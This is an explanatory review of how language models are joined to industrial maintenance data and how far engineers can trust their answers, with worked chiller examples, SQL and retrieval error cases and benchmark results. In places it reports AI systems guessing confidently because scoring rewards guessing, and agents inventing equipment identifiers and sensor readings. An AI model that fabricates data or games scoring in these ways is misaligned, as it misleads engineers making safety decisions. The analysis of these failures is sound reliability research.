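# Industrial knowledge models and their reliability for engineering decisions

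## What an industrial knowledge model is

An industrial knowledge model combines a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with an industry's existing records and reference knowledge, including sensor readings, maintenance histories, manuals and catalogues of how equipment fails. Engineers type questions in ordinary language and use the answers to diagnose faults, choose maintenance work or draft safety analyses. How far they can rely on an answer depends on the language model, the records and the method used to connect them.

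### The knowledge behind one decision

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that makes cold water for air conditioning in a large building or data centre. Suppose an alarm indicates that Chiller 6 is delivering less cooling than it should. The operator can stop it and lose capacity, or keep it running until the next planned service and risk wrecking the compressor. To choose, an engineer has to know what the chiller is doing now, what the alarm means, how chillers of this kind fail, and what work technicians have already done on it.

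No single system holds all of that. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had to collect the pieces from several places to build *AssetOpsBench*, which tests AI systems on this sort of maintenance question. The test uses data from real data-centre equipment (four chillers and two air handling units).

| What the engineer needs | Where it sits | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Current and past behaviour | Building management system; SkySpark, an analytics platform | 2.3 million readings of temperature, power, load and so on, at fifteen-minute intervals |
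| Meaning of an alarm | Rules from the site's own experts | 77 alert rules, with 46 links from rules to failure codes |
| How such machines fail | A reliability library | 53 failure entries |
| What has already happened | IBM Maximo, a maintenance management program | About 4,200 work orders over eleven years |

None of these sources listed which sensor would reveal which failure. The failure library describes symptoms in general terms, while each site has its own names for its sensors, so a person or a program has to match them. In AssetOpsBench, a language model does this.

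The records are also untidy. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reviews a competition based on the same test, in which one question identified a single machine by both an everyday name and an equipment number, "Chiller 9 (CWC04009)". Technicians often write up their work afterwards, so the dates on work orders do not line up exactly with the sensor readings.

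Some of the evidence may not exist yet. Lost cooling capacity can point to age-related erosion of the impeller, the spinning wheel that compresses the refrigerant. The signs of worn bearings are vibration, noise and falling oil pressure, but none of the eleven chiller sensors that Patel and colleagues list as representative measures vibration or oil pressure. The best answer to the engineer might well be to get an oil sample before deciding anything.

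### What a language model does, and why it can be fluently wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token in a sequence, picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty, 2024) describes such models as "highly sophisticated autocomplete engines". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 570 gigabytes of text. Developers then train the model further on answers that people wrote, and on people's rankings of the model's own answers.

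This procedure does not store each fact as a separate entry that someone could look up, date or correct. Language models reproduce a great deal of factual knowledge. *Data Therapist* (2025), a paper on using them to draw out what experts know, notes that they do so less consistently and reliably than a conventional knowledge base. If an engineer asks for the oil pressure limit on a particular compressor, the model will produce a plausible number whether or not the correct one was in its training text.

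A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to two causes. The first is statistical: where the training data give no way of telling a true statement from a false one, some errors will follow, much as they would in any classification task. The second is the way developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth zero, so guessing always scores higher on average. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would score higher only above 90% confidence. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, resemble the first test, although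 decisions about plant are much more like the second.

Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training on their preferences pushes models towards making up detailed answers.

Opinions differ on how far hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If the proof holds, the practical goal is to manage and disclose errors. The paper also cites encouraging evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating their own chance of being right on multiple-choice and true/false questions, though engineering questions rarely take those forms.

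Industrial knowledge models are used where the stakes are higher than in ordinary chatbot use. Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty point out that a wrong guess about a chemical process can be dangerous, whereas a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. They argue that engineering, unlike most text, has physical laws and technical knowledge that a system can use in addition to word statistics.

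### Structured data, knowledge graphs and failure tables

Most of a plant's records are structured data, meaning data in fixed fields, such as the machine number, date and failure code on a work order. A remark that a technician types below those fields is unstructured. A knowledge base is broader than structured data. It is an organised store of what people believe about a subject, and it may contain rules and procedures as well as measurements.

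A knowledge graph is a database of things and the named relations between them. For example, it might record that "sensor 12 monitors chiller 6" and "chiller 6 contains compressor 2", so software can follow the links from a sensor reading to a component. In *Large Knowledge Model*, Chen (2023) writes that graphs are accurate and let a person trace the reasoning but are hard to scale and poor at generalizing beyond what they contain, whereas language models cover far more ground but hallucinate. The main argument for combining them is that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

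However, a bare entry in a graph has no date, conditions, method or evidence attached. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, illustrates this problem with protein databases. If two records disagree about the same site on a protein, they may contradict each other or describe observations made under different conditions, and there is no way to tell which from the bare entries. Two notes on normal oil pressure present the same problem if one was taken at full load and the other at half load.

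A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of how equipment can fail, why, and with what result. In AssetOpsBench, each entry covers the part, the physical process that degrades it, the stresses that speed this up, the resulting defect, the ways of detecting it, the repair time, the criticality and the preventive task. For bearing wear, the causes include poor lubrication, misalignment and shock loading, and the detection methods are oil analysis and vibration monitoring. An FMEA involves a good deal of expert judgement, so two competent teams may fill it in differently.

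### Lee and Su's framework

Lee and Su (2023), of the University of Maryland, called one version of this combination an "industrial large knowledge model", or ILKM. They first posted *A Unified Industrial Large Knowledge Model Framework in Smart Manufacturing* in December 2023 and revised it in July 2024. They reason that general language models learn mostly from general text and so lack the specialised knowledge a factory needs, and they propose four steps to supply it.

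Developers first build a "large knowledge library" by gathering a company's data, sorting it by subject, and dividing it into material for people to read (documents, annotated images, program code) and structured data from machines (sensor readings, logs, operating parameters).

In the second step they turn the readable material into instruction data. Each item has a domain label, a problem and a solution. An item for the chiller might have the label "centrifugal chillers, lubrication", the problem "oil pressure falling, bearing noise" and the solution "take an oil sample and inspect the bearings".

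The third step produces a domain language model. Developers continue training an existing model on the library's material for that domain, then fine-tune it by training it further on the instruction items. Lee and Su list other techniques that could help, including retrieval, which places relevant passages in the model's input before it answers. Retrieved documents are easier to replace than facts the model absorbed in training. Lee and Su leave the choice between retrieval and fine-tuning open.

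In the fourth step, the domain language model acts as an expert adviser and proposes how to tackle a specific problem, and human experts may steer it. A second language model, which writes code, then builds a new machine-learning model to carry out the proposal. The sensor data come in at this point, to train and test the new model. So in the ILKM as Lee and Su drew it, the language model helps to build a separate tool that analyses Chiller 6's latest readings, rather than looking them up itself to answer the engineer.

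The table comparing ILKMs with general language models covers eight points. The ones that bear on reliability are that an ILKM draws on private industrial data rather than public text, offers depth in one field rather than breadth, and is better suited to real-time decisions. A company can also host an ILKM on its own computers, which gives it more control over confidential data. These contrasts are plausible but less clear-cut than they appear in the table, since a general model with access to a company's records would belong in both columns. The real-time claim needs more support, because industry-specific training does not by itself give a model current readings.

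Lee and Su also propose a "6S Principle" for development: specialized domain knowledge, scrutability, safety, scalability, sustainability, and systematization and standardization. The two closest to an engineer's concerns are safety and scrutability, in the ordinary sense of being open to inspection. Accuracy is not listed separately.

*A unified industrial large knowledge model framework in Industry 4.0* (Lee and Su, 2024) is a journal perspective article that proposes a framework and contains no experiment. Lee and Su did not build the four-step system or measure its answers. To guard against bad answers, the framework relies on subject experts to evaluate, validate and refine the solutions. A later section looks at the evidence on how well experts do this when they already have a fluent answer in front of them.

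*Rethinking industrial artificial intelligence* (Lee and Su, 2025) comes closer to a system that an engineer could question. It describes a maintenance assistant that draws on knowledge graphs, indexed manuals and past maintenance logs, with labels for machine type, operating conditions and fault category, so that a question about excessive vibration gets an answer for the right machine. This too is only a description. The paper reports 99.47% accuracy in sorting gearbox recordings into seven conditions, but that score belongs to a conventional classifier working on vibration signals. The language model helped the researchers read earlier papers and write code, so the figure does not measure how often an ILKM answers engineers correctly. Lee and Su add that the framework still requires human guidance.

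### Other meanings of "large knowledge model"

The phrase has at least three other meanings, which makes the literature easy to misread. Chen uses it for a general-purpose model that developers would train on many forms of knowledge, including graphs and logic, with a knowledge base separate enough for people to verify and update. His five "A"s are augmented pretraining, authentic knowledge, accountable reasoning, abundant coverage and alignment with knowledge. Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty use it for hybrid systems that would combine machine learning with physical laws in fields such as chemical engineering. Zappa acknowledges the looser uses but defines a large knowledge model as one that outputs references to stored claims, from which readable text is then generated.

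From here on, "industrial knowledge model" means a system that answers technical questions by combining a language model with an industry's own structured data and knowledge bases. This definition is broader than Lee and Su's proposal because it does not require fine-tuning or a particular sequence of steps. "ILKM" refers only to their framework.

### What reliability means for an engineering decision

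An engineer deciding about Chiller 6 needs four things from an answer, and a system can provide any one of them without the others.

The answer has to be true of the specific machine in its current condition, not just of machines like it. "Vibration monitoring will catch bearing wear" is sound advice about chillers in general, but it doesn't help with a chiller that has no vibration sensor. An answer can also be accurate but about the wrong machine, which can easily happen when the same chiller has two names.

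An industrial knowledge model has to be stable when a question is reworded. A system that answers yes to both "Can Chiller 6 run until Friday?" and "Must Chiller 6 stop before Friday?" contradicts itself and doesn't help the operator. Questions that look similar can still need different answers. One AssetOpsBench question asks for Chiller 9's predicted energy use in the week of 27 April 2020, and another asks for a prediction for the following week using data from the week of 27 April. The first has no forecast because the chiller's power input was zero from 20 to 25 April, while the second calls for one. A system can also be stable but wrong if it reads the same wrong record every time.

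Traceability means that a reader can follow each statement back to the work order, sensor reading or manual page behind it. Zappa suggests measuring this as the share of statements in an output that lead back to a stored claim or a recorded computation. A traceable answer can still be wrong if, for example, the work order is mistaken, but tracing it lets the engineer find the mistake.

The last property is the ability to signal when the answer is unknown. For the first Chiller 9 question, Patel and colleagues count a response as correct if it explains that the data are insufficient, and as a failure if it gives a confident forecast. Recognizing an unknown answer is hard because an empty search result is ambiguous. If Maximo holds no bearing repairs for Chiller 6, there may have been none, or nobody may have logged them. Zappa proposes that the people who maintain a knowledge base declare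 which regions of it are complete, and as of what date, so that software can refuse questions outside them. He has not built this part yet, and he calls it an open question how coarse such declarations can be before the refusals become unreliable. A system that answered "unknown" to everything would never mislead an operator but would be no help with the alarm, so a fair test has to count needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

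## How language models are connected to engineering data, and where errors enter

Suppose an engineer types, "How often did chiller 6 alarm this year, and which failure modes fit?" The engineer needs a count, which has one right answer if the records are complete, and a judgement about which kinds of failure would explain those alarms. In this invented example, the plant's database holds 37 alarm records for chiller 6 in 2026, and the company has several thousand pages of manuals, service reports and failure tables.

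Developers have five main ways to connect a language model to that material. They can train the model on it, retrieve passages from it, have the model write a database query, let the model call other software, or check the model's output before the engineer sees it. Many systems combine several of these.

### Fine-tuning on domain text

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model and a set of domain examples, usually questions with reference answers. Training software runs the model on each example, measures how far the output is from the reference, and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to bring it closer. When the engineer later asks about chiller 6, the model receives only the question.

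A model fine-tuned on chiller manuals might give a good general account of what low oil pressure suggests. It can't supply the count of alarms, because some of the 37 will have come after its training ended, and it never stored the earlier ones as records that can be counted. It will probably produce a number anyway. Its facts can also go out of date. If the manufacturer lowers a pressure limit in a service bulletin, the old limit stays in the weights until someone retrains the model.

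Lee and Su's framework depends on training examples but doesn't supply any, and writing them by hand is slow. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them from 906 public Panasonic documents, totaling 7,525 pages. Software first converted each page to text. It had problems on 291 pages, 236 of them because of tables, where technical documents keep many of their numbers. The team also dropped every image. The language model then received one or more pages and a sample question to imitate, and wrote a multiple-choice question with five options and an answer key.

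The team wanted the trained model to cope with imperfect retrieval, so they asked for training examples covering five relations between a question and its pages: the pages are useless, one page gives clues without stating the answer, several pages together give such clues, one page states the answer, or several pages together state it. Including useless pages is sensible because real searches often return them. But the instruction for those items also demands an accurate, detailed answer, which has to come from the memory of the model writing the examples. So about a fifth of the training items train the model to answer without support, when an engineer would often prefer to be told that the documents don't cover the question.

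Filters then removed badly formed items, such as questions with answer options that had no text after the letter. They removed about 10,300 of the 23,910 questions written by an open model (Qwen3-30B), but only 143 of the 26,395 written by Claude Opus 4.6. None of the filters tested whether the answer key was right, so a wrong answer in the correct format could pass into both the training data and the benchmark.

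Light fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, had almost no effect on the four-billion-parameter model that Bakhtiari and colleagues used. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, raised its score on 1,000 held-out questions from 28.5% to 42%. The same larger model generated both the training questions and the held-out ones, so part of that gain comes from the small model learning to match the larger model's answers.

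On reworded questions from a separate test about sensors and failures, the small model scored 0% both before and after fine-tuning. Guessing should get some multiple-choice questions right, so the zero scores may reflect the format of the answers more than missing knowledge.

Training on new material can also overwrite old knowledge. The version trained on Qwen's questions lost 1.26 percentage points on a general-knowledge test, and nearly 11 points on the test's moral scenarios subject. The version trained on Claude's questions lost almost nothing overall.

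### Retrieval from manuals

Retrieval supplies documents to a language model without changing its weights. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the common version. Software extracts the text from the documents and splits it into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the software stores the vectors in a database. When a user asks a question, the software converts it to a vector in the same way, finds the closest chunks (say the top ten) and adds them to the model's input. The model writes its answer from those chunks but, in this basic form, does not help choose them.

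*From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that drafts FMEAs from operating and maintenance manuals. A language model first prepares the manuals by removing page numbers, headers and footers and writing a summary of each table. The system then searches the summaries instead of the tables, so if a summary leaves out the relevant row, the search will probably miss the table.

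Retrieval can work well for the second half of the engineer's question, because one good passage listing the causes of low oil pressure may be enough.

A search that returns a fixed number of passages can't be relied on to find every record needed for a count. Suppose each alarm record is a separate passage and the system retrieves ten. Even if all ten concern chiller 6 and this year, 27 of the 37 matching records never reach the model. The model might answer "ten", or "eight" if two of the passages are about chiller 9. Nothing in its input shows that there are more. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting requires finding every relevant passage, whereas ordinary question answering needs only one good one, and that later steps can't recover what the search missed.

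Raising the limit to 100 passages might work here, if the search ranked all 37 alarms in the top 100 and the model counted them correctly. But the engineer can't know beforehand how many passages are enough, because that depends on the number of alarms, which is what the engineer was asking. *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports a test on solar-cell research in which a model given eight passages got none of the counting questions right.

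Retrieval can also return the wrong passage. Han and colleagues asked questions that named a paper by its title and requested the highest efficiency it reported. Ordinary keyword search put the right paper among the eight passages at least 94% of the time. Adding a second model to re-rank the results cut this to 49% for questions on older papers and 65% for newer ones, because the re-ranker favoured passages about record efficiencies in other people's papers. For chiller 6, the equivalent would be a vivid account of bearing failure in another make of compressor. Words with more than one meaning cause trouble too. Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues give the example of "casing", which is one thing on a pump and another on a window.

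A superseded revision is harder to spot because it is about the right machine. Two revisions of a manual are nearly identical, so their vectors are too. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with PyTorch, a programming library that added a setting in version 2.1. Version 2.0 doesn't have the setting, but when the researchers asked about it for that version, the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, below the pages for later versions that describe it.

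They argue that the software must discard passages from the wrong versions before it compares meanings. In a plant, this requires a record of which revision applies to chiller 6, which may not be the newest if the machine is old.

Even a perfect filter cannot retrieve a passage that says when a limit changed if no document announces the change. The answer has to be found by comparing two revisions. To handle such questions, Stuhlmann and colleagues compare successive versions in advance and store the differences.

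### Query generation over tables and graphs

With query generation, the model receives the question and a schema, which is a description of the tables, their columns and the values they can hold. It writes a query, the database executes it, and the model turns the result into a sentence. For the alarm count, a correct query in SQL, the usual language for databases, might be:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM alarms
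WHERE equipment IN ('CH06', 'Chiller-6')
  AND raised_at >= '2026-01-01'
  AND raised_at <  '2027-01-01'
```

The database goes through every row and returns 37. It would return 3,700 just as easily. The model never has to see the records.

Now suppose the model writes both dates a year too early. This is an easy mistake, because a language model has no clock and can only infer the date from its training data unless the software supplies it. The query still runs and returns 21, the number of alarms in 2025, so the engineer reads that chiller 6 has alarmed 21 times this year. The machine is right and the number is believable. An engineer who remembers about 20 alarms last year would conclude that nothing has changed, when alarms are up by three quarters.

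Other slips produce other believable numbers.

| Slip in the query | Count returned |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Last year's dates | 21 |
| Only the name "CH06", when nine alarms are under "Chiller-6" | 28 |
| All events counted, including 18 that are work orders or anomalies | 55 |
| Alarms joined to failure modes before counting, with two modes per alarm | 74 |

The last two slips are easy to make with real data. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* quotes a question that asks for a chiller's events sorted into work orders, alerts and anomalies, so an "event" there could be any of the three. The engineer's question also makes the join a natural step, because it asks about alarms and failure modes together.

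A join can also lose alarms. In AssetOpsBench, at least 31 alert rules have no link to a failure code, so an ordinary join would silently drop every alarm those rules raised.

Units cause similar errors. A filter for chilled water above 10 degrees is useful if the column is in Celsius, but matches every reading if it is in Fahrenheit.

Database software rejects a malformed query and returns an error message, which the system can pass back to the model for another try. *TAHOE* (2026) calls these syntax errors and separates them from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Every wrong count in the table comes from a semantic error. The database can't flag these errors because each query is valid, though it answers a different question from the one the engineer asked. Finding the mistake takes a known correct answer or a person who reads the query.

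Asking the model to check its own work has limited benefit. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that self-correction did not fix semantic errors, such as confusion between columns with similar names. Alarm tables have many such columns. A single alarm may have separate times for when it was raised, when an operator acknowledged it, and when it cleared.

*SQLens* (2025) gives an example of a query that returned 0 when the correct answer was 26. For an alarm count, a false zero might be the worst error, because it suggests that nothing is wrong. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) describes a query that gives the right answer only on the current data, which testing can easily miss. For example, if every alarm so far is recorded under "CH06", a filter on that name alone gives the right count until a technician logs one as "Chiller-6".

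Two studies have sorted these mistakes into types. *Query and Conquer* (2025) lists wrong or invented columns, mismatched data types, missing or misused totals, faulty conditions and bad joins. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) found that choosing the wrong table accounted for 22% of semantic errors on one benchmark and 35% on another, and that models often put the wrong quantity on the top or bottom of a ratio. These shares apply to older models. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4o removed about half to four fifths of the semantic errors.

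Language models that query databases still make errors. Han and colleagues gave a small model access to a database that has no built-in function for the median. On questions comparing medians between periods, the model used the average instead. The queries ran, but nearly all the answers were wrong. On counting questions, the model did far better with the database than with text passages, but it was still right only about 40% of the time.

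Some errors come from mistakes developers make when describing the data to the model. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) turned the AssetOpsBench records into a knowledge graph and had a model write queries over it. Their first schema description gave generic labels instead of the names of the data fields, so the model's queries used a failure mode's "properties" instead of its "name". After they corrected the description, the share of answers that passed on questions about failure modes and sensors rose from 30% to 93%.

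The paper also has a small example of the missing date filter. To show how easy it is to count with a graph, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ask how many events one chiller had in 2019 and print the query. The query filters by equipment number but not by date, so as printed it would count events from every year. They may have shortened it for the page, but a reader could look at it several times without noticing the omission.

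A query also counts only what is in the table, so it will miss an alarm that a technician silenced and mentioned only in a free-text note. Software can extract such notes into tables, but Zhu and colleagues warn that this is costly and often produces low-quality tables. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that AssetOpsBench is unusually clean, and that real plants have scanned manuals, old spreadsheets and sensors stuck at zero.

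### Calls to tools

Some questions need a calculation because no stored record contains the answer. To judge which failure modes fit, the engineer might want to know whether chiller 6 is using more power for the same cooling, or what its load will be next week. A model working as an agent receives a list of tools with descriptions. It picks one, writes the arguments (the inputs the tool needs), and gets the result back. Then it either calls another tool or writes the answer.

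The typical error is a wrong argument in a data query. For example, one AssetOpsBench question asks for Chiller 6's cooling load in the last week of 2020, which the model has to turn into a start and end date. The week could be 25 to 31 December, or the calendar week that began on Monday 28 December and ran into January. Both ranges will return data, so the query will not fail if the model picks the wrong one.

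A similar error can occur with forecasting tools. A week of Patel and colleagues' fifteen-minute data contains 672 readings. Suppose a forecasting tool expects its horizon as a number of readings, but the language model passes 168, the number of hours in a week. The tool then returns a smooth forecast that covers only 42 hours and would miss a peak load on the fifth day.

Some incorrect tool arguments are invented. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru examined failures of the original AssetOpsBench agents and found nonexistent equipment identifiers and made-up sensor readings. A tool will usually reject an identifier that doesn't exist, but not a real identifier for the wrong chiller.

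Errors matter more when a language model calls a solver, because the model must supply a whole mathematical problem as the input. A solver takes an objective (for example, the lowest energy cost), the quantities it may change, and the constraints on them, and searches for the best settings. If the language model leaves out a limit on compressor speed, the solver won't account for it, and the settings it returns may exceed that limit.

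Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *little m*, built an agent that drafts such problems for process plants in three stages. First, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads the engineer's description and the process diagram, and marks each piece of information as sufficient, partly missing or critically missing. Second, it proposes a single strategy. Third, it writes out the variables, objective and constraints, with a meaning, unit and data source for every symbol. The agent waits for the user's confirmation after each of the first two stages, and the user also reviews the final draft.

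The agent also retrieves entries from a knowledge base of 55 recurring situations. One describes an evaporator whose product concentration drifts when the feed changes. It lists several control methods, when each makes sense, and the information an engineer would need first. Ye and colleagues use the symptom to find the entry, not to diagnose the problem.

In one case, a hot stream of 20 kilograms a minute at 434 kelvin and a cold stream of 40 kilograms a minute at 293 kelvin flow into a mixing tank. The outflow should be 60 kilograms a minute at 340 kelvin. The agent asked whether the task involved a steady state or a change over time, and it left the tank's volume, the flow limits and the starting temperature as symbols instead of making up values, which seems right.

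The trace also appears to contain a unit error. The equation for the tank's temperature multiplies flows in kilograms per minute by temperatures and divides by V, defined as the tank's volume, but the units balance only if V is the mass of liquid in the tank. An engineer who entered the volume of a water tank in cubic metres would get a temperature that responds a thousand times too fast, and a solver could solve the equation without reporting an error.

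In a preference test by Ye and colleagues, eight PhD students and postdocs compared anonymous drafts from three systems on 20 textbook cases. They gave little m 66% of their votes for the best draft overall, compared with the one third expected by chance. Ye and colleagues didn't run a solver, and they say their results don't show that the drafts are feasible or physically valid.

### Checks by rules and probabilistic models

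Developers can also put a check between the model and the engineer. The check passes or rejects a draft answer, query or plan, or sends it to a person.

The simplest checks are rules about the format of a model's output. In the FMEA system of Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, a rule-based parser cleans up the model's text and extracts a structured record that a database will accept. *SPIN* (2026) applies rules to the plans that an agent writes for AssetOpsBench-style tasks, and rejects a plan that leaves out required lines, skips a task number, or assigns a task to an agent that isn't on the allowed list. These checks are useful because a broken plan wastes time and may crash the software. But a correctly formatted plan to fetch the alarms of chiller 9 would pass even if the engineer had asked about chiller 6.

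Rules about content catch more errors. One might require that when a question contains "this year", the dates in the query fall in the current year. That would prevent the false 21, but it wouldn't help with "since the last overhaul", which no rule covers. Another might allow only failure modes listed in the company's failure library. That would block invented failure modes, but also real ones missing from the library, which might be the ones the engineer most needs to know about.

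A probabilistic model can estimate how likely a diagnosis is, whereas a rule can only accept or reject it. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, pairs such a model with a language model to diagnose rotating machinery from its vibration. Software first reduces the vibration signal to features such as its strength at the shaft's rotation frequency and at twice that frequency. A naive Bayes classifier then assigns a probability to each of seven states (six faults and healthy). It multiplies how common each state is by how likely each feature would be in that state, treating the features as unrelated.

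The language model gets the same features, a set of charts, and the classifier's diagnosis with its probability, and then makes its own diagnosis. The model's confidence is the share of repeated runs that reach the same answer.

If the two diagnoses agree and the higher confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts that diagnosis. If they disagree, it accepts the language model's diagnosis only if the model's confidence reaches the threshold and exceeds the classifier's by a set margin. In all other cases, it abstains and asks for human review or more data.

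In one case, the classifier diagnosed a gear fault with 46.6% confidence. The language model correctly diagnosed looseness with 85% confidence, citing strong vibration at twice the shaft speed. With an illustrative confidence threshold of 80% and a required margin of 20 points over the classifier, the rule would accept the language model's diagnosis. If the classifier's confidence had been 70%, the margin would have been only 15 points and the system would have abstained.

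When the classifier and the language model disagree, the system never adopts the classifier's answer. At most, it abstains. The language model therefore mainly checks the classifier, while the classifier provides only a weak statistical check on the language model. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the language model sees the classifier's answer before giving its own.

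Other faults are on neither model's list. A refrigerant leak is a common way for a chiller to fail, but it isn't one of the seven states, so the classifier would still divide all of its probability among those seven.

Wu reports 67.1% accuracy for the classifier alone and 95.7% for the combination, on a test set of about 210 samples. Finally, temperature scaling adjusts the stated confidences so that diagnoses given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.188 to 0.041.

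These results are good, but two inconsistencies are reasons to be careful with them. Wu calls the data "simulated" in one place and says in another that they come from machinery in a real industrial environment. Also, two of the summary scores, one based on the error rate and the other on accuracy, should add up to 1 by Wu's definitions, but they add up to 1.48 for the classifier and 1.09 for the full system. The gain may well be real, but another team would need to reproduce it.

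### How errors in successive steps combine

A system that answers the chiller question has to get several things right in a row. Say it finds the right machine and table 95% of the time, writes a correct query 95% of the time, and matches the alarms to failure modes correctly 97% of the time. Then the whole answer is right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.875.

About one answer in eight is wrong, although no single step fails more than one time in twenty.

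The multiplication assumes that a failure in one step does not change the chance of a failure in another, and that the answer is right only if every step is. The first assumption is doubtful in practice, because an ambiguous question or an oddly named machine can cause several steps to fail at once. The overall figure would be 0.95 if all the failures fell on the same questions and 0.87 if they never coincided.

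Assuming that steps fail independently hardly matters for three accurate steps, but it matters a great deal for an agent that takes ten steps at 95% accuracy each. Under that assumption, the probability that all ten steps are right is about 0.60, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Developers can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on cases where all the earlier steps were right, because those figures can be multiplied whether or not the steps are independent.

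Where to put the checks also matters. Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues note that listing a wrong component in an FMEA leads to wrong degradation mechanisms for that component, so they have an expert correct each list before the model generates the next.

An automatic check at the end also helps. If it caught half the wrong answers in the chiller example and never rejected a right one, about 6.6% of the answers that passed would be wrong, down from 12.5%. The improvement would probably be smaller if the checker were another language model that also took "this year" to mean 2025.

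### What provenance proves

For the alarm count, provenance would consist of the table's name, the text of the query, the time it ran, and perhaps the rows themselves. These prove that the number came from those rows by that calculation, but not that the calculation fits the question, so the incorrect count of 21 has provenance as complete as the correct count of 37.

The mistake is visible in the provenance, but only to someone who reads the SQL, and many engineers won't. It would help more if the software showed the filter in words beside the number, such as "21 alarms, 1 January to 31 December 2025". The software should build that text from the query itself, because text written by the language model may repeat the same mistake.

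Provenance can't show that the records are complete or that the source is current. An answer can accurately cite page 40 of a manual that is two revisions out of date.

A fact's presence in a knowledge graph doesn't show that it is true. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's graph had no entry for a type of equipment, such as an electric motor, they had a language model write its failure modes and sensors into the graph and tagged each one as model-derived. This added 201 entries for ten equipment types, and a model judge accepted the resulting answers to 72 of 88 questions. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru say that such facts can be incomplete or wrong until someone checks them against an authority. The final answer also has to include the tags. If it lists two failure modes for a motor without them, the engineer can't tell whether each came from reliability engineers or from a model.

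The label on a whole system can mislead in the same way. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also built a version with no language model, in which prewritten programs answered 139 questions "from the graph". When they logged what the programs did, only 86 of the answers came from a graph query, and the other 53 came from domain knowledge that the developers had written into the programs. Those answers may be good, but an engineer would need to see the program to trace them.

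For the second half of the engineer's question, the source might be a manual page that lists bearing wear as a cause of low oil pressure, but that page can't show that chiller 6 has worn bearings.

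## Tests of industrial knowledge without access to company data

A language model needs background knowledge to interpret records, even when its input contains the right ones. For example, it often relies on its training to connect falling oil pressure in a chiller to worn bearings. A closed-book test measures this knowledge by having the model answer without documents, databases or tools. A correct answer must therefore come from the model's parameters, from reasoning or from luck.

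A language model's score on a test without company data doesn't predict how well a whole industrial knowledge model will do. Good records can supply a fact that the language model never learned, and a faulty query can spoil an answer that the language model would have got right from memory. The score matters most for the parts of an answer that no record supports, and for cases where a search finds nothing and the model answers anyway.

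### The questions in IndustrialKnowEval

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind for industry. The team, mostly at Beihang University, collected 12,151 texts from research papers, standards, technical specifications and textbooks. The texts cover the aerospace, electric power, chemicals, petroleum, metallurgy, automotive and rail sectors. For each text, Alibaba's language model Qwen-Plus wrote four questions with reference answers, one at each of four levels.

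| Level | Form of question | How an answer scores | GPT-6-sol | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Four options, one right | Right or wrong | 0.897 | 0.704 |
| Comprehension | Four options, one right | Right or wrong | 0.929 | 0.779 |
| Reasoning | Four options, two or more right | Right only if the model picks exactly the right set | 0.726 | 0.507 |
| Engineering application | Written answer | Marks from a model judge | 0.762 | 0.686 |

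The levels describe kinds of task, not degrees of difficulty. One reasoning question is about the effects carbon dust could have on a spacecraft entering Titan's atmosphere. An engineering application question is about how to find a leak in a spacecraft's fluid lines when no sensor detects leaks directly, which is similar to the problems maintenance engineers face.

Seven technical specialists from companies, one for each sector, and fifteen experienced researchers helped design the instructions for Qwen-Plus and review the questions it generated. Automatic checks removed 3,100 of the 48,604 questions, and human reviewers removed another 2,222, leaving 43,282.

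The rejects included 745 questions that nobody could answer without the source document, such as one about the efficiency of a particular prototype transformer at 85% load. The reviewers seem to have missed some. One question that survived is about which factors threaten underground mines "according to TOPSIS analysis", a method of ranking options against several criteria. Fourteen of the 18 models got it wrong, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on the result of one specific assessment. Another refers to "the described radar emitter classification framework" but includes no description. An experienced engineer would probably get these wrong too, so the scores somewhat understate what the models know.

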